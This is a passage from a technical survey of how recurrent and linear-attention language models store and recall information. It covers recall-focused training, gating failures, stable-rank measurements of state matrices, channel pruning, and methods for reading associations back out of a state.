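The form of a question also affects how large the gap between softmax attention and recurrent models appears. When Lindqvist and Orvieto asked ordinary questions about a document, the two kinds of model often scored about the same. They then replaced each question with the four words that came just before the answer in the document. To rule out answers from general knowledge, they also swapped the true answer for a random substitute throughout the document. On TriviaQA questions, the softmax model produced the substitute 16.4%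 of the time with the original question and 73.8% with the four preceding words. Kimi Delta Attention went from 14.4% to 60.3%. Both models could often produce the same answer when given a better cue, so most failures on the original questions were not caused by a missing stored value.

Copying is a more demanding test. The model reads a passage and then predicts a second copy of it token by token, always with the correct preceding tokens as input. Because some tokens are predictable from the wording alone, Lindqvist and Orvieto also measured accuracy on the passage without an earlier copy. The softmax model reached 95.4% on passages of 2,048 tokens and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was close to its accuracy without the source, about 50%, so it gained almost nothing from having read the passage. (The softmax model also fell, to 33%, because passage and copy together exceeded the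 length it had trained on.)

Fine-tuning on copying raised DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens to 99.8%, and further training on longer passages brought it to 98% at 16,384 tokens. The size of the state had not changed, so the original model's state could have held far more of the passage than the model retrieved from it. However, the fine-tuning also reduced DeltaNet's next-token accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%. That loss leaves the fine-tuned model of little use as a language model, though the experiment still shows what the architecture can learn.

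### Rewarding recall during training

Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore looked for milder changes to training. The first repeats sentences by copying short spans, averaging 64 tokens, from one place in a training text to a later place in the same text, until the copies make up about 10% of the tokens. This raises the share of tokens that complete a repeated rare pair from 1.7% to 2.86%.

The second change gives more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. The model processes each text twice, once in full and once in windows of at most 512 tokens. For each token, let

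$$\Delta = \log p_{\text{full}} - \log p_{\text{short}}$$

be the gain in log-probability from the longer context. If $\Delta$ is greater than 1, the token's loss counts $e^{\Delta}$ times, up to a maximum of 5. All other tokens count once, as do tokens with fewer than 128 tokens before them in their window. The method can only reinforce recall that has already begun to work. A distant cue that the model does not yet use produces no gain and so receives no extra weight.

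The next table gives results for models trained with both changes during the last fifth of training, and for one model trained with them throughout. Document extraction means finding a named attribute, such as a film's director, in a document. The last column gives the average perplexity on two standard language-modelling tests, and lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Recall training | Document extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
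|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax | Last fifth | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | None | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Last fifth | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Throughout | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |

Kimi Delta Attention's extraction score more than doubled when both changes applied throughout training, but its perplexity rose by 1.8 points. All four recurrent models with recall training in the last fifth of training also had a lower loss on distant repeated pairs than the softmax model with standard training.

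But softmax attention improved too. When both kinds of model received the same recall training in the last fifth of training, the extraction gap narrowed only from 31 points to 26. On distant repeated pairs, the gap in loss shrank by 29% to 40%, depending on the recurrent layer. A lack of incentive therefore explains a good part of the recurrent models' poor recall, but less of their disadvantage relative to softmax attention.

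The gains were also uneven. In needle tests with 4,096 tokens, recall training lowered Gated DeltaNet's accuracy on one task from 72% to 4% under one wording of the prompt, but raised it from 62% to 88% when the prompt used an exact prefix. When the model received the correct earlier tokens of each answer, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%. A single wrong token makes a generated answer count as a failure, so scores on generated answers can exaggerate changes in the underlying memory. Each setting had only one training run.

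### Failure at sixteen pairs

Another 2026 study, Zhang's *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, seems to contradict the capacity results. It mainly examines how much working memory different forms of reasoning provide, but it includes an associative-recall test. Plain linear attention answered 98% of queries correctly with 8 pairs, 11% with 16 and 9% with 24, while softmax attention answered nearly all of them. Zhang uses plain linear attention as an example of a model whose compressed state limits recall.

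The state was very probably not full. Zhang varied the state dimension from 4 to 128 in models of width 128. If the number of entries in a layer's state is the state dimension times 128, the largest state had 16,384 entries, enough for about 500 pairs by Lindqvist and Orvieto's rule. The vocabulary of 64 tokens should have made the task even easier. If storage had been the limit, the largest state should have done best, but the best result for 16 pairs came from a state dimension of 8.

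Differences in training could explain the failure. Zhang used one learning rate, 0.0003, and trained on 768,000 sequences (12,000 steps of 64). Lindqvist and Orvieto tried several learning rates and trained each model on 12.8 million sequences, nearly 17 times as many. Zhang's plain version of the layer may also have lacked a short convolution, which Zhang mentions only when describing the gated version. Without one, the plain version would have had to learn another way to bring each key and value together.

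Other work supports this explanation. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) found that the learning rate can determine whether a recurrent model solves MQAR, and that a coarse search over learning rates harms recurrent models more than softmax attention. Orvieto co-wrote both that paper and the capacity study, so they are not independent. *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* (2026) trained on 32 pairs first and then on 64, 128 and 256, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01. Even the lowest was more than three times Zhang's. In *Voltic* (2026), seven models averaged above 99.8% over tests with 16 and 64 pairs, although that version of the task presents every pair three times.

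*Variational Linear Attention* (2026) reports a similar failure. With 24 pairs and heads of dimension 32, DeltaNet scored 1%, and linear and softmax attention both scored about 7 to 8%. The paper attributes DeltaNet's low score to new writes that damage old associations. Softmax attention keeps every key and value, so it cannot fail for that reason. Poor training is therefore a more likely cause of at least some of these results.

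Zhang's gated linear attention did improve with a larger state. With 16 pairs, its average accuracy rose from 23% at the smallest dimension to 99% at the largest. Training had a large effect here too. At a state dimension of 16, five runs that differed only in their random starting weights and data order scored between 35% and 92%. A larger state may make a solution easier to find as well as provide more room to store pairs. Zhang notes that optimisation accounts for part of the recall gaps in the literature, but no experiment has varied the learning rate, training length and convolution separately to establish which one caused plain linear attention to fail.

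### When the query comes first

A layer normally has to store a text before later tokens show which parts are needed. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) avoided this difficulty by naming a person at the start of the prompt, then listing a phonebook and requesting that person's ten-digit number. The model could in principle ignore every other entry. They tested two models built from Mamba-2 layers, one from Nvidia with 8 billion parameters and one from Mistral with 7.3 billion. Each layer's state holds about a million values, far more than are needed to store ten digits.

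In the notation used here, the Mamba-2 update is

$$S_t = e^{-a\Delta_t} S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, v_t k_t^\top ,$$

where $a$ is a positive trained constant and $\Delta_t$ is a gate that each head computes from the current token's vector. (This $\Delta$ is unrelated to the training weight above.) A large gate fades the old state and writes the token strongly. A small gate leaves the state almost unchanged. To solve the phonebook task, the gates should be large at the digits of the right number and small at the other entries.

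Accuracy fell steadily as the phonebook grew. Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" in front of the right entry, which added at most two tokens. On long phonebooks, this more than doubled the accuracy of Nvidia's model. The prompt had already named the person, so the added word only made information the model already had available next to the number.

To find out where the number was lost, Yarden and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from trained weighted sums of the values in a vector recorded inside the model. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the vector contains the information in an easily accessible form, although the model may not use it. For this test, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and tried to predict the target's profession from the state after the model had read the entry.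 The probes did better, and succeeded in earlier layers, when the entry had a flag. Much of the loss therefore happened while the model was writing to the state or preserving its contents, before it tried to read the answer.

Probes can only show a correlation, so the next experiment used activation patching, which records an internal quantity while a model runs on one input and inserts it into a run on another. If the output changes, the quantity has a causal effect on it. Yarden and colleagues recorded the gates at the ten digits of the target number in a phonebook with the flag, then inserted them into a run without the flag and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose nearly to the level with the flag. The reverse substitution lowered accuracy to the level without the flag.

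They also multiplied the ordinary gates at those ten digits by a constant. A large constant brought accuracy close to 100%, and a small one brought it close to zero. The state could therefore hold the number, and the later layers could read it. But the researchers used their knowledge of the right entry to choose which gates to strengthen, so the result does not show that a layer could compute such gates from the text by itself.

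Further probes point to a delay in identifying the target entry. Without the flag, a token's vector took nearly ten layers to clearly indicate whether the token belonged to that entry, compared with one or two layers with the flag. The gates began to reflect this information several layers after the vectors did. Patching successive layers showed that the early and middle layers contributed most of the gain in accuracy. Many of these layers processed the digits before their gates could distinguish the target from the other entries.

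Interference still matters despite these findings. A state that is large enough for the task can still become crowded with entries the task does not need if the gates fail to exclude them. Each of these entries adds interference and weakens what was stored before it.

Part of this explanation should also apply to delta-rule models. Gated DeltaNet also computes its forget gate and write strength from the current token's vector, so they can depend on the token's relevance only after earlier layers have added that information to the vector. However, Gated DeltaNet sets forgetting and writing separately, whereas Mamba-2 controls both with one number. Gated DeltaNet's writes also depend on what the state already contains. In hybrids, an early softmax layer might bring information about the query to the right entry sooner. Yarden and colleagues tested neither delta-rule models nor hybrids, and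 their phonebook is much more regular than ordinary text. Their result also provides little evidence about the usual case, in which the query comes last, because no gate can select the relevant entry in advance.

### A full state, poor writes or weak incentives

A full state is a weak explanation for why the 340-million-parameter models recall less than they could on texts of a few thousand tokens. One layer of that size can learn to retrieve over 3,000 random pairs, and each model has 20 layers. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* finds that recall in a simplified form of Mamba depends on the state size multiplied by the number of layers, so more layers add capacity. But a language model's state must also carry information other than these pairs, which leaves less room for recall than MQAR suggests. A low-rank state would be a sign of unused room, and *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*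 (2026) provides a framework for analysing this inefficiency.

Larger states do help in practice. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) extended Gated DeltaNet with a much larger memory, and the model reads and writes only a small part of it for each token. With the same parameter count and computation, the larger memory improved in-context learning and retrieval from long texts, which is evidence that state size can limit a trained model. But sparse addressing also keeps most writes away from most stored content, so the improvement could come from better separation of the associations as well as from the extra capacity.

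Models other than Mamba-2 also provide evidence that poor writing and erasing limit recall. In one needle test, Lindqvist and Orvieto hid a number in a text that repeated the same sentence. With standard training and about 2,000 tokens, all three delta-rule models found the number in at least 99% of cases, while gated linear attention found it in 10%. The memory account predicts this difference, because the delta rule writes almost nothing when a stored pair recurs.

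Training on recall does not guarantee good gates, either. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, with the state frozen while the layer produced the copy. Although all the layers had the same state size, their accuracy differed widely:

| Layer | Forget gate | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | None | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet | None | 90.4% |
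| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention | One per head | 83.7% |
| Gated linear attention | One per key channel | 66.8% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One per key channel | 48.5% |

In Kimi Delta Attention, 43.7% of the key channels lost half their content in less than one token, making them almost useless for storage. Gated DeltaNet had learned to forget almost nothing. Fixing Kimi Delta Attention's gates at 1 after training reduced accuracy to 0.4% instead of recovering the lost capacity, because the rest of the layer had adapted to the gates. These measurements come from one training run per layer and do not predict recall in language models, where Kimi Delta Attention was the best of the four recurrent layers.

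The incentive explanation has the most direct experimental support, since recall improved when only the training changed. Ordinary training might do little to improve recall because recall has little effect on the average loss. Repeated rare pairs account for 1.7% of tokens, and DeltaNet's loss on them is 0.18 nats higher than that of softmax attention. Closing this gap completely would lower DeltaNet's average loss over all text by only about 0.003 nats. The gap on the remaining tokens is just 0.04 nats per token, but it contributes more than ten times as much to the average.

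But the softmax model learned to copy long passages from the same text with the same objective, so the weak incentive was enough for it and not for the recurrent model. Recurrent layers therefore appear to need more training on the same lookup to learn it, which fits their greater sensitivity to the learning rate on MQAR. Softmax attention can select an item with a longer query vector, whereas a recurrent layer has to learn distinguishable keys, along with writes and gates that preserve the association until it is recalled.

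## What do the state matrices of trained models look like?

The capacity results treat every entry of a state matrix as usable for storage. The state matrices of a trained model can show how much of that capacity the model uses. Researchers usually count the directions in which a state stores something and measure the strength of each.

Every matrix is a sum of outer products of the form

$$S = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

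where the vectors $b_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors $a_i$. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. A query equal to $b_i$ returns a read of length $\sigma_i$ in the direction $a_i$. This looks like a list of stored pairs, but the $b_i$ are generally not the keys that the head wrote. The small memory of the earlier sections,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

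has the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Its singular values are 3.19 and 2.19, and its strongest query direction is about $(0.19, 0.98)$.

The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. Each write adds one outer product, which raises the rank by at most one, so after $t$ tokens the rank is at most $t$. It also cannot exceed $d_k$ or $d_v$. Both limits still hold when the model uses the delta rule or forget gates, because a delta-rule correction is also an outer product and decay cannot raise the rank. On real text, though, small variations soon make nearly all singular values nonzero, even if most are close to zero.

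The stable rank takes strength into account:

$$\mathrm{sr}(S) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

It equals 1 if only one direction has nonzero strength and reaches $d$, the smaller of $d_k$ and $d_v$, if all directions are equally strong. For the small memory it is $15/10.19 = 1.47$ out of a possible 2. Dividing by $d$ gives the rank utilisation, here 0.74.

Very different states can have the same stable rank. With $d = 128$, seven equal singular values and 121 zeros give a stable rank of 7. One singular value of 1 and 127 of about 0.22 also give 7, although that state uses all 128 directions.

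### A stable rank of about seven

Philipp Nazari and Konstantin Rusch's *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* measured the states of a 370-million-parameter DeltaNet with $d_k = 128$ while it read web text. Utilisation averaged 0.053 over all heads, or a stable rank of about 7. Individual heads ranged from 0.01 to 0.16, or a stable rank of just over 1 to about 20. In the heads with the lowest utilisation, one direction carried almost all of the state's strength.

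If an additive memory holds many random pairs, the entries of its state matrix behave like independent random numbers, and the matrix's stable rank is about $d/4$. For $d = 128$ that is 32, or a utilisation of 0.25. This is a better standard for these numbers than 1, which even a crowded memory does not reach. DeltaNet's average is about a fifth of 0.25.

Nazari and Rusch relate stable rank to how evenly the keys spread over the available directions. Let $K_t$ be the matrix with all keys so far as its columns, and let $\kappa(K_t)$ be its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. Under the additive rule,

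$$\mathrm{sr}(S_t) \;\ge\; \frac{\nu}{\kappa(K_t)^2},$$

where $\nu$ is the stable rank of the part of the values that contributes to the state. The same bound holds for the delta rule if the corrections $\beta_t(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)$ take the place of the values. Evenly spread keys therefore guarantee a high stable rank, provided the values also vary. The bound does not work in reverse, so uneven keys need not produce a low one.

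The bound is probably too weak to explain anything about this DeltaNet. The median condition number over heads was 529 in a combined sample of its keys and queries. If the keys alone have a similar condition number, the bound guarantees a stable rank of at least $128/529^2$, which is below 0.001, but every nonzero matrix has a stable rank of at least 1.

A more specific explanation is that all keys share a direction, which the layer's design makes likely. Before DeltaNet scales a key to length one, it applies SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, to every entry. SiLU can return large positive numbers but nothing below about $-0.28$, so the average key entry in each channel tends to be positive. If the inputs to SiLU are independent standard normal numbers, two unrelated keys have an average dot product of about 0.12 instead of zero. By a rough calculation, an additive memory filled with random values stored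 under such keys has a stable rank between 7 and 8 instead of 32, although it still has full rank.

The calculated value is close to the measured one partly by coincidence. At every write, the delta rule reads the state along the shared direction and subtracts part of the result, which should keep that direction from growing as it does under the additive rule. Still, the calculation shows that a state can have a stable rank of 7 without being empty.

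### Small errors in the query

A lopsided state can also make a read fragile. Take a state with singular values 10 and 1,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query $(0,1)$ returns $(0,1)$, but the slightly wrong query $(0.1, 1)$ returns $(1,1)$, so a 10% error in the query becomes a 100% error in the read. The content stored in the weak direction is intact, but a head can recover it only with a query that has almost no component along the strong direction.

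Nazari and Rusch prove that the worst such amplification equals the condition number of the state, which is at least $1/\sqrt{u}$ for a utilisation of $u$. At $u = 0.053$ this lower bound is 4.3, but the worst case can be much larger. In the example, the bound is 1.4 and the actual amplification is 10. Amplification may be much smaller for a typical query, since the worst case needs a query along the weakest direction and an error along the strongest.

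The same imbalance affects training, because the gradient that adjusts the query weights passes through the state and is small along directions with small singular values. A model might therefore be slow to learn to read the associations it stores along those directions.

### Removing half of the key channels

If the weak directions hold nothing useful, a model should work without them. Nazari and Rusch tested a version of this idea by deleting key channels and the matching query channels from trained models, which removes the corresponding columns of the state. Rotating the keys and queries together beforehand could in principle have turned the least-used directions into channels without changing the delta rule's output. But these models also apply a separate short convolution to each channel, and a rotation would mix channels with different filters.

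They compared several ways of choosing the channels. Their rank-based method keeps a set of channels on which the keys and queries spread as evenly as possible. A gradient-based method keeps the channels whose weights most affect the training loss. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after removing half the channels, before any retraining.

| Model | Full state | Rank-based choice | Gradient-based choice | Random choice |
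|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 370M | 29.8 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 1,032.6 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 16.7 | 20.5 | 18.3 | 41.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 370M | 28.8 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 35.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1.3B | 16.8 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 18.8 |

If the channels are chosen well, half of the state can be removed with little effect on ordinary prediction. In the smallest model, even removing three quarters of the channels with the rank-based method raised perplexity only to about 42. At that level, 26 of the 32 channels kept in a typical head were the same under both methods, compared with 8 expected from random selection. The utilisation of the reduced states rose to 0.17, mainly because they had fewer dimensions, while their stable rank fell from about 6.8 to 5.4.

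After light fine-tuning, the larger Gated DeltaNet with half its state reached a perplexity of 16.3, compared with 16.8 for the original. The original was not fine-tuned this way, so the comparison does not show that halving the state improves prediction.

Recall suffered much more than perplexity. These are scores for the larger Gated DeltaNet after rank-based pruning and fine-tuning:

| Test | Full state | 20% removed | 50% removed |
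|---|---|---|---|
| One needle, 2,000 tokens | 93.1 | 91.1 | 81.9 |
| One needle, 4,000 tokens | 81.3 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| All RULER tasks, 4,000 tokens | 38.8 | 35.4 | 27.5 |
| Extracting attributes from web pages | 51.2 | 45.5 | 37.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 40.5 | 39.9 | 36.4 |

So the channels that ordinary prediction hardly needs do contribute to recall. This fits the hypothesis that capacity follows state size, but it does not prove that the original state was full. As the previous section explained, fine-tuning on ordinary web text gives little reward for recall, so it may have restored prediction without restoring recall. Nazari and Rusch also report detailed rank measurements for the small DeltaNet but recall tests for this larger gated model, so the two sets of results describe different states.

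In the 9-billion-parameter hybrid Qwen3.5, the same cut to the recurrent layers had almost no effect on recall. The needle score at 4,000 tokens stayed at 100, and the RULER average fell from 93.9 to 93.6. Nazari and Rusch think this is probably because the softmax layers, which kept their full caches, can find the needle without the recurrent ones, although the hybrid is also larger and was trained differently.

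Another comparison in the same work shows a limit of rank measurements. After the rank-based method removed half the channels of the small DeltaNet, perplexity was 32.1 when the method used only the queries to choose channels and about 286,000 when it used only the keys. The channels that best represent the keys are evidently not the ones needed to read from this model's state. Singular values describe only what a head has written, so a strong direction may contribute little to the output if queries rarely point along it. The larger Gated DeltaNet showed no such contrast, with perplexities of 22.0 for queries alone and 21.9 for keys alone.

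### Heads with full rank and heads with almost none

*State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the rank of the Gated DeltaNet states in Qwen3-Next, a larger hybrid model, as it processed text. In about half of the heads, the rank rose towards the maximum of 128 and stayed there, which seems at first to contradict the low ranks in DeltaNet. In the other half, it remained very low throughout.

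To get these numbers, Sun and colleagues counted the singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest one, and this count can be much higher than the stable rank. A state with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01 has a rank of 128 by this count but a stable rank of 1.01. The heads that reach 128 could therefore have singular values as uneven as DeltaNet's. Heads with a low count must also have a low stable rank.

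The division between heads persisted throughout a text. In most layers, the order of the heads by rank early in the text (for example, at token 128) correlated above 0.9 with their order much later (at token 2,048). The same heads had high ranks on ordinary prose, computer code and mathematical papers. High-rank and low-rank heads both occurred in every recurrent layer, with no visible pattern.

The exception was text that repeated the same characters or numbers in a loop, where the ranks dropped and then rose and fell in step with the loop. The ranks would be expected to drop if the state is an associative memory, because repeated keys add no new directions while the forget gate fades the old ones.

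Sun and colleagues also give a proof that the order of the heads stays stable, but it explains little about this model. It uses the additive rule without a forget gate and assumes that ranks never fall, although they do fall on the looping texts. It also assumes that if a head's rank fails to grow for one token, it will never grow again. A repeated token followed by a new one would break that assumption.

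To find out what the two groups do, they removed each in turn and tested two versions of the model, one of which writes out long reasoning before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and heads removed | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | Needle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, none | 75.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Standard, high-rank | 68.8 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Standard, low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 46.9 |
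| Reasoning, none | 78.1 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning, high-rank | 65.6 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning, low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 43.8 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that high-rank heads are largely redundant. They suggest that these heads store every token until interference obscures the content, while low-rank heads store a few important items with little interference. Removing the heads with the highest combined rank and magnitude reduces state memory by 38.9%.

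The evidence for redundancy is weak. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions and that the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% would be a single question. In the reasoning model, losing the high-rank heads lowered the needle test score by 28 points, so those heads were not redundant there. The softmax layers could also hide part of the damage in either version, as they seem to have done in Qwen3.5.

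The forget gate may explain the low-rank heads more simply. If a head halves its state at every token, anything written 14 tokens ago has less than one ten-thousandth of its original strength, so the head's rank by this measure would be at most about 14, whatever the text contains. With a gate above about 0.93, at least 128 tokens stay above that threshold, and the rank can reach its maximum. The low-rank heads may therefore have a very short memory and supply information about the last few words.

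Removing the low-rank heads would then disrupt almost everything the model does. The one failure that Sun and colleagues describe in detail fits this account. Without its low-rank heads, the model repeatedly accepted and rejected the same correct expression in a geometry problem, which is a broader failure than forgetting a number. A model in that condition would also fail a needle test, even if the needle were still in its state. Comparing each head's rank with its average gate would test the idea directly.

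### RWKV-7 at ordinary and extreme lengths

RWKV-7's developers compared its states with those of RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 and found no large outliers among RWKV-7's entries. Beyond 32 tokens, RWKV-7's states also had a lower stable rank than those of the older versions. Yet RWKV-7 is better at recall, so a higher stable rank does not reliably indicate a better memory. RWKV-7 may need fewer directions because it erases old content as it writes, whereas the older versions only add new content and let old content fade. The versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that this is the cause.

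Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SANE*, examined a 0.4-billion-parameter RWKV-7 far beyond the 4,096-token length of its fine-tuning texts. Within that length, most state entries were smaller than 0.1, but a few reached 10 to 20. Entries this large can dominate the stable rank. In a 64-by-64 head with one entry of 15 and all others below 0.1, the stable rank is below 1.2, even if thousands of the small entries hold useful content.

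The large entries grew as the text got longer. At 528,000 tokens they stood out in a few layers and heads, and by 10 million tokens some exceeded 100. The total magnitude passed $10^{19}$ near 20 million tokens, after which the numbers overflowed. Perplexity worsened over the same span. Most entries remained small throughout, so Lin and colleagues conclude that the model failed because a few parts of its states grew out of control, not because the states filled up evenly.

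They attribute the growth to repeated writes and to the update itself, which can amplify old content. Because RWKV-7 erases at a separate rate in each channel, an erasure can lengthen a stored key. For example, suppose that nothing decays, nothing new is written, and the removal key alternates between $(0.6,0.8)$, with erasure only in the first channel, and $(0.8,0.6)$, with erasure only in the second. The stored content eventually grows by about 16% every two tokens, even though each step looks like a removal. RWKV-7's developers proved that such growth cannot occur when the erase rates stay the same from token to token, but the trained model computes new rates for every token. Plain DeltaNet cannot amplify old content in this way because its erasure never lengthens a stored key.

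To stop the growth, Lin and colleagues limited the size of every entry after each block of 16 tokens. They replaced each entry $s$ with $\tau\tanh(s/\tau)$, which leaves small entries almost unchanged and keeps large ones below $\tau$. The model computes $\tau$ for each head, scaled by a fixed setting. They fine-tuned the model with this limit and evaluated it on eleven mathematics tests, with and without 100 million tokens of other text before each question.

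| Setting of the limit | Average accuracy, no earlier text | After 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 43.9% | Overflow |
| 1 (strictest) | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 35.6% |
| 5 | 43.5% | 33.5% |
| 7 | 43.9% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 44.1% | 0.2% |

Limiting the large entries kept the model working, so they were a cause of the failure. With a setting of 8 the numbers stayed finite, but the model could no longer solve the problems. The strictest setting lowered the score on short texts by only 2.4 points, which suggests the model does not depend much on the size of its largest entries. But the model had adapted to the limit during fine-tuning, and each mathematics problem contained all the information needed to answer it. These tests therefore do not show whether the model could still recall anything from the earlier text.

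### Wasted capacity, compact storage or hidden associations

A low stable rank is compatible with at least three accounts of how a trained model uses its memory.

The first explanation is wasted capacity: training has not taught the model to spread its keys and values, so most of the state stays empty. Single layers trained only on recall store far more than language models with the same state size retrieve, which supports this explanation, as does the small effect of pruning on perplexity. But pruning also reduces recall, which is evidence against the strongest version of the explanation, that the weak directions hold nothing.

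Another possible explanation for a low stable rank is that the state stores information compactly. Text may require few directions at a time, and a good update rule does not write what the state can already return. RWKV-7 supports this explanation because it has a lower stable rank and better recall. If the explanation is right, a low stable rank would be a sign of efficiency, and the model could use more directions when a text required them.

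Alternatively, one strong direction may hide the rest. If keys share a component, they write part of every value along it, and these writes add up to make the largest singular value far larger than the others. The effect of SiLU makes such a shared component plausible. Individual associations then sit in the weaker directions, where they barely affect the stable rank. Reading them requires accurate queries, so the model may store some associations that it struggles to retrieve.

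One experiment on a purely recurrent model could distinguish between the three. The model reads a text containing a list of new key-value pairs and is then asked for the values. Just before the first question, the experimenter decomposes each state into its singular directions and deletes all but the strongest few. In a control run, the experimenter instead deletes the same total squared magnitude along random directions. The experimenter then repeats both runs with longer lists, recording the stable rank each time.

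| Account | Recall with only the strongest directions | Longer lists, intact state |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted capacity | Almost unchanged | Stable rank stays low, recall fails early |
| Compact storage | Almost unchanged | Stable rank rises, recall holds |
| Hidden associations | Falls sharply | Stable rank stays low, recall holds |

The timing of the cut matters. Channel pruning and head removal change the model for the entire text, so they affect both what it writes to the state and what it can read from it. A cut just before the question leaves all earlier writes unchanged. Results should also be reported separately for each head, since utilisation in the small DeltaNet varied more than tenfold between heads and the explanation may differ between them.

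## Can the stored associations be read from the state?

The key-value pairs that a head wrote while the model read a document cannot be recovered from the head's final state matrix alone, because many different lists of pairs add up to the same matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the state responds along each direction, but they don't identify the pairs. Someone who also has the model's weights, the text or a record of the forward pass can learn much more.

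### One matrix, many tables

The small memory of the earlier sections,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

holds the value $(2,1)$ at the key $(1,0)$ and the value $(-1,3)$ at $(0,1)$. As the first section showed, writes at the keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ could have produced the same four entries.

Every state has this ambiguity. Take any $d_k$ unit vectors $u_i$ at right angles to each other. Their outer products $u_i u_i^\top$ add up to the identity matrix, so

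$$S = S \sum_i u_i u_i^\top = \sum_i (S u_i)\, u_i^\top .$$

Every orthonormal basis of the key space is a complete set of keys for the same state, with $S u_i$ as the value at basis vector $u_i$. For $d_k = 128$, choosing one basis means fixing 8,128 independent angles. Real heads allow still more possibilities, because their keys can overlap and can outnumber the dimensions. Decay adds another ambiguity, because an old pair that has lost half its strength contributes the same amount to the state as a new pair with the same key and a value half as long.

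The singular value decomposition gives the key-value table in which the keys are orthogonal to one another and so are the values. Nothing about text makes a model store orthogonal values, so the singular vectors need not match any token's write. *WriteSAE* (2026) describes an extreme case in a trained DeltaNet, where the strongest singular direction in one head carries 97.8% of the state's squared magnitude. Because the layer has no forget gate, that direction combines all the earlier writes and resembles their average, so it can't be used to identify any single write.

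Other exact decompositions have the same limitation. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) splits the states of Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Mamba-2 into a "sink" and a content part. After the head's normalisation, the sink acts as a bias and a gain. The content part is a product of factors that the method can compress but that do not correspond to individual tokens. Narrowing the possible decompositions to the actual writes requires an outside constraint, such as a learned dictionary of a head's typical writes.

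The ambiguity about which pairs the model wrote has no effect on what it does next. If two texts leave a purely recurrent model with the same states in every layer, and the same recent tokens in any short convolution, the model makes the same predictions after both, even if it wrote different pairs. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) uses this argument to prove that the states of a pure Gated DeltaNet model must be able to hold at least $n-1$ bits for the model to answer any of $n$ yes-or-no questions about a table of $n$ bits. The states together therefore contain everything the model can still use from the earlier text, but they are difficult to interpret.

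### Reading with a known key

The simplest way to inspect a state is to multiply it by a key and examine the result. If the forward pass was recorded, the original keys are available, and Li and colleagues used them this way to test how well old values survived under different update rules. Without a record, a person can run the model on short candidate phrases and collect the keys it computes. This should work best in the first layer, where a key depends only on a token and perhaps a few neighbours. In higher layers, the key for the same word can depend on all the preceding text, so a key taken from another text may fail to retrieve the stored value.

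A state returns a vector for every key, even one the head never wrote. For the unwritten key $(0.6, 0.8)$, the small memory returns $(0.4, 3.0)$, which is longer than the stored value $(2,1)$. Telling whether a key was written therefore requires a baseline, such as the reads for similar items that the document does not mention. A list of candidate values also helps, because picking the best match tolerates far more interference than recovering the value exactly.

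Alternatively, a person can save the states of all layers, append a question and let the model compute its own queries. A wrong answer does not prove that the association is missing. Lindqvist and Orvieto's models often failed to answer an ordinary question but produced the answer when prompted with the exact words that had preceded it in the document.

### Tracing a read to earlier tokens

With a record of all keys, values and gates, one can split any read exactly into contributions from individual tokens. Under the additive rule, the weight on the value $v_i$ is the dot product $a_{t,i} = k_i \cdot q_t$. These weights form a table with one row per earlier token and one column per query, like the one that softmax attention computes.

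For the delta rule, begin by separating the newest write from the rest of the state:

$$S_t q_t = \beta_t (k_t \cdot q_t)\, v_t + S_{t-1}\big(q_t - \beta_t (k_t\cdot q_t)\, k_t\big).$$

The first term is the newest token's contribution. The second is a read of the previous state with an altered query, and the same step applies to it. So start with $r_t = q_t$ and work backwards through the text:

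$$a_{t,i} = \beta_i\,(k_i \cdot r_i), \qquad r_{i-1} = r_i - a_{t,i}\, k_i .$$

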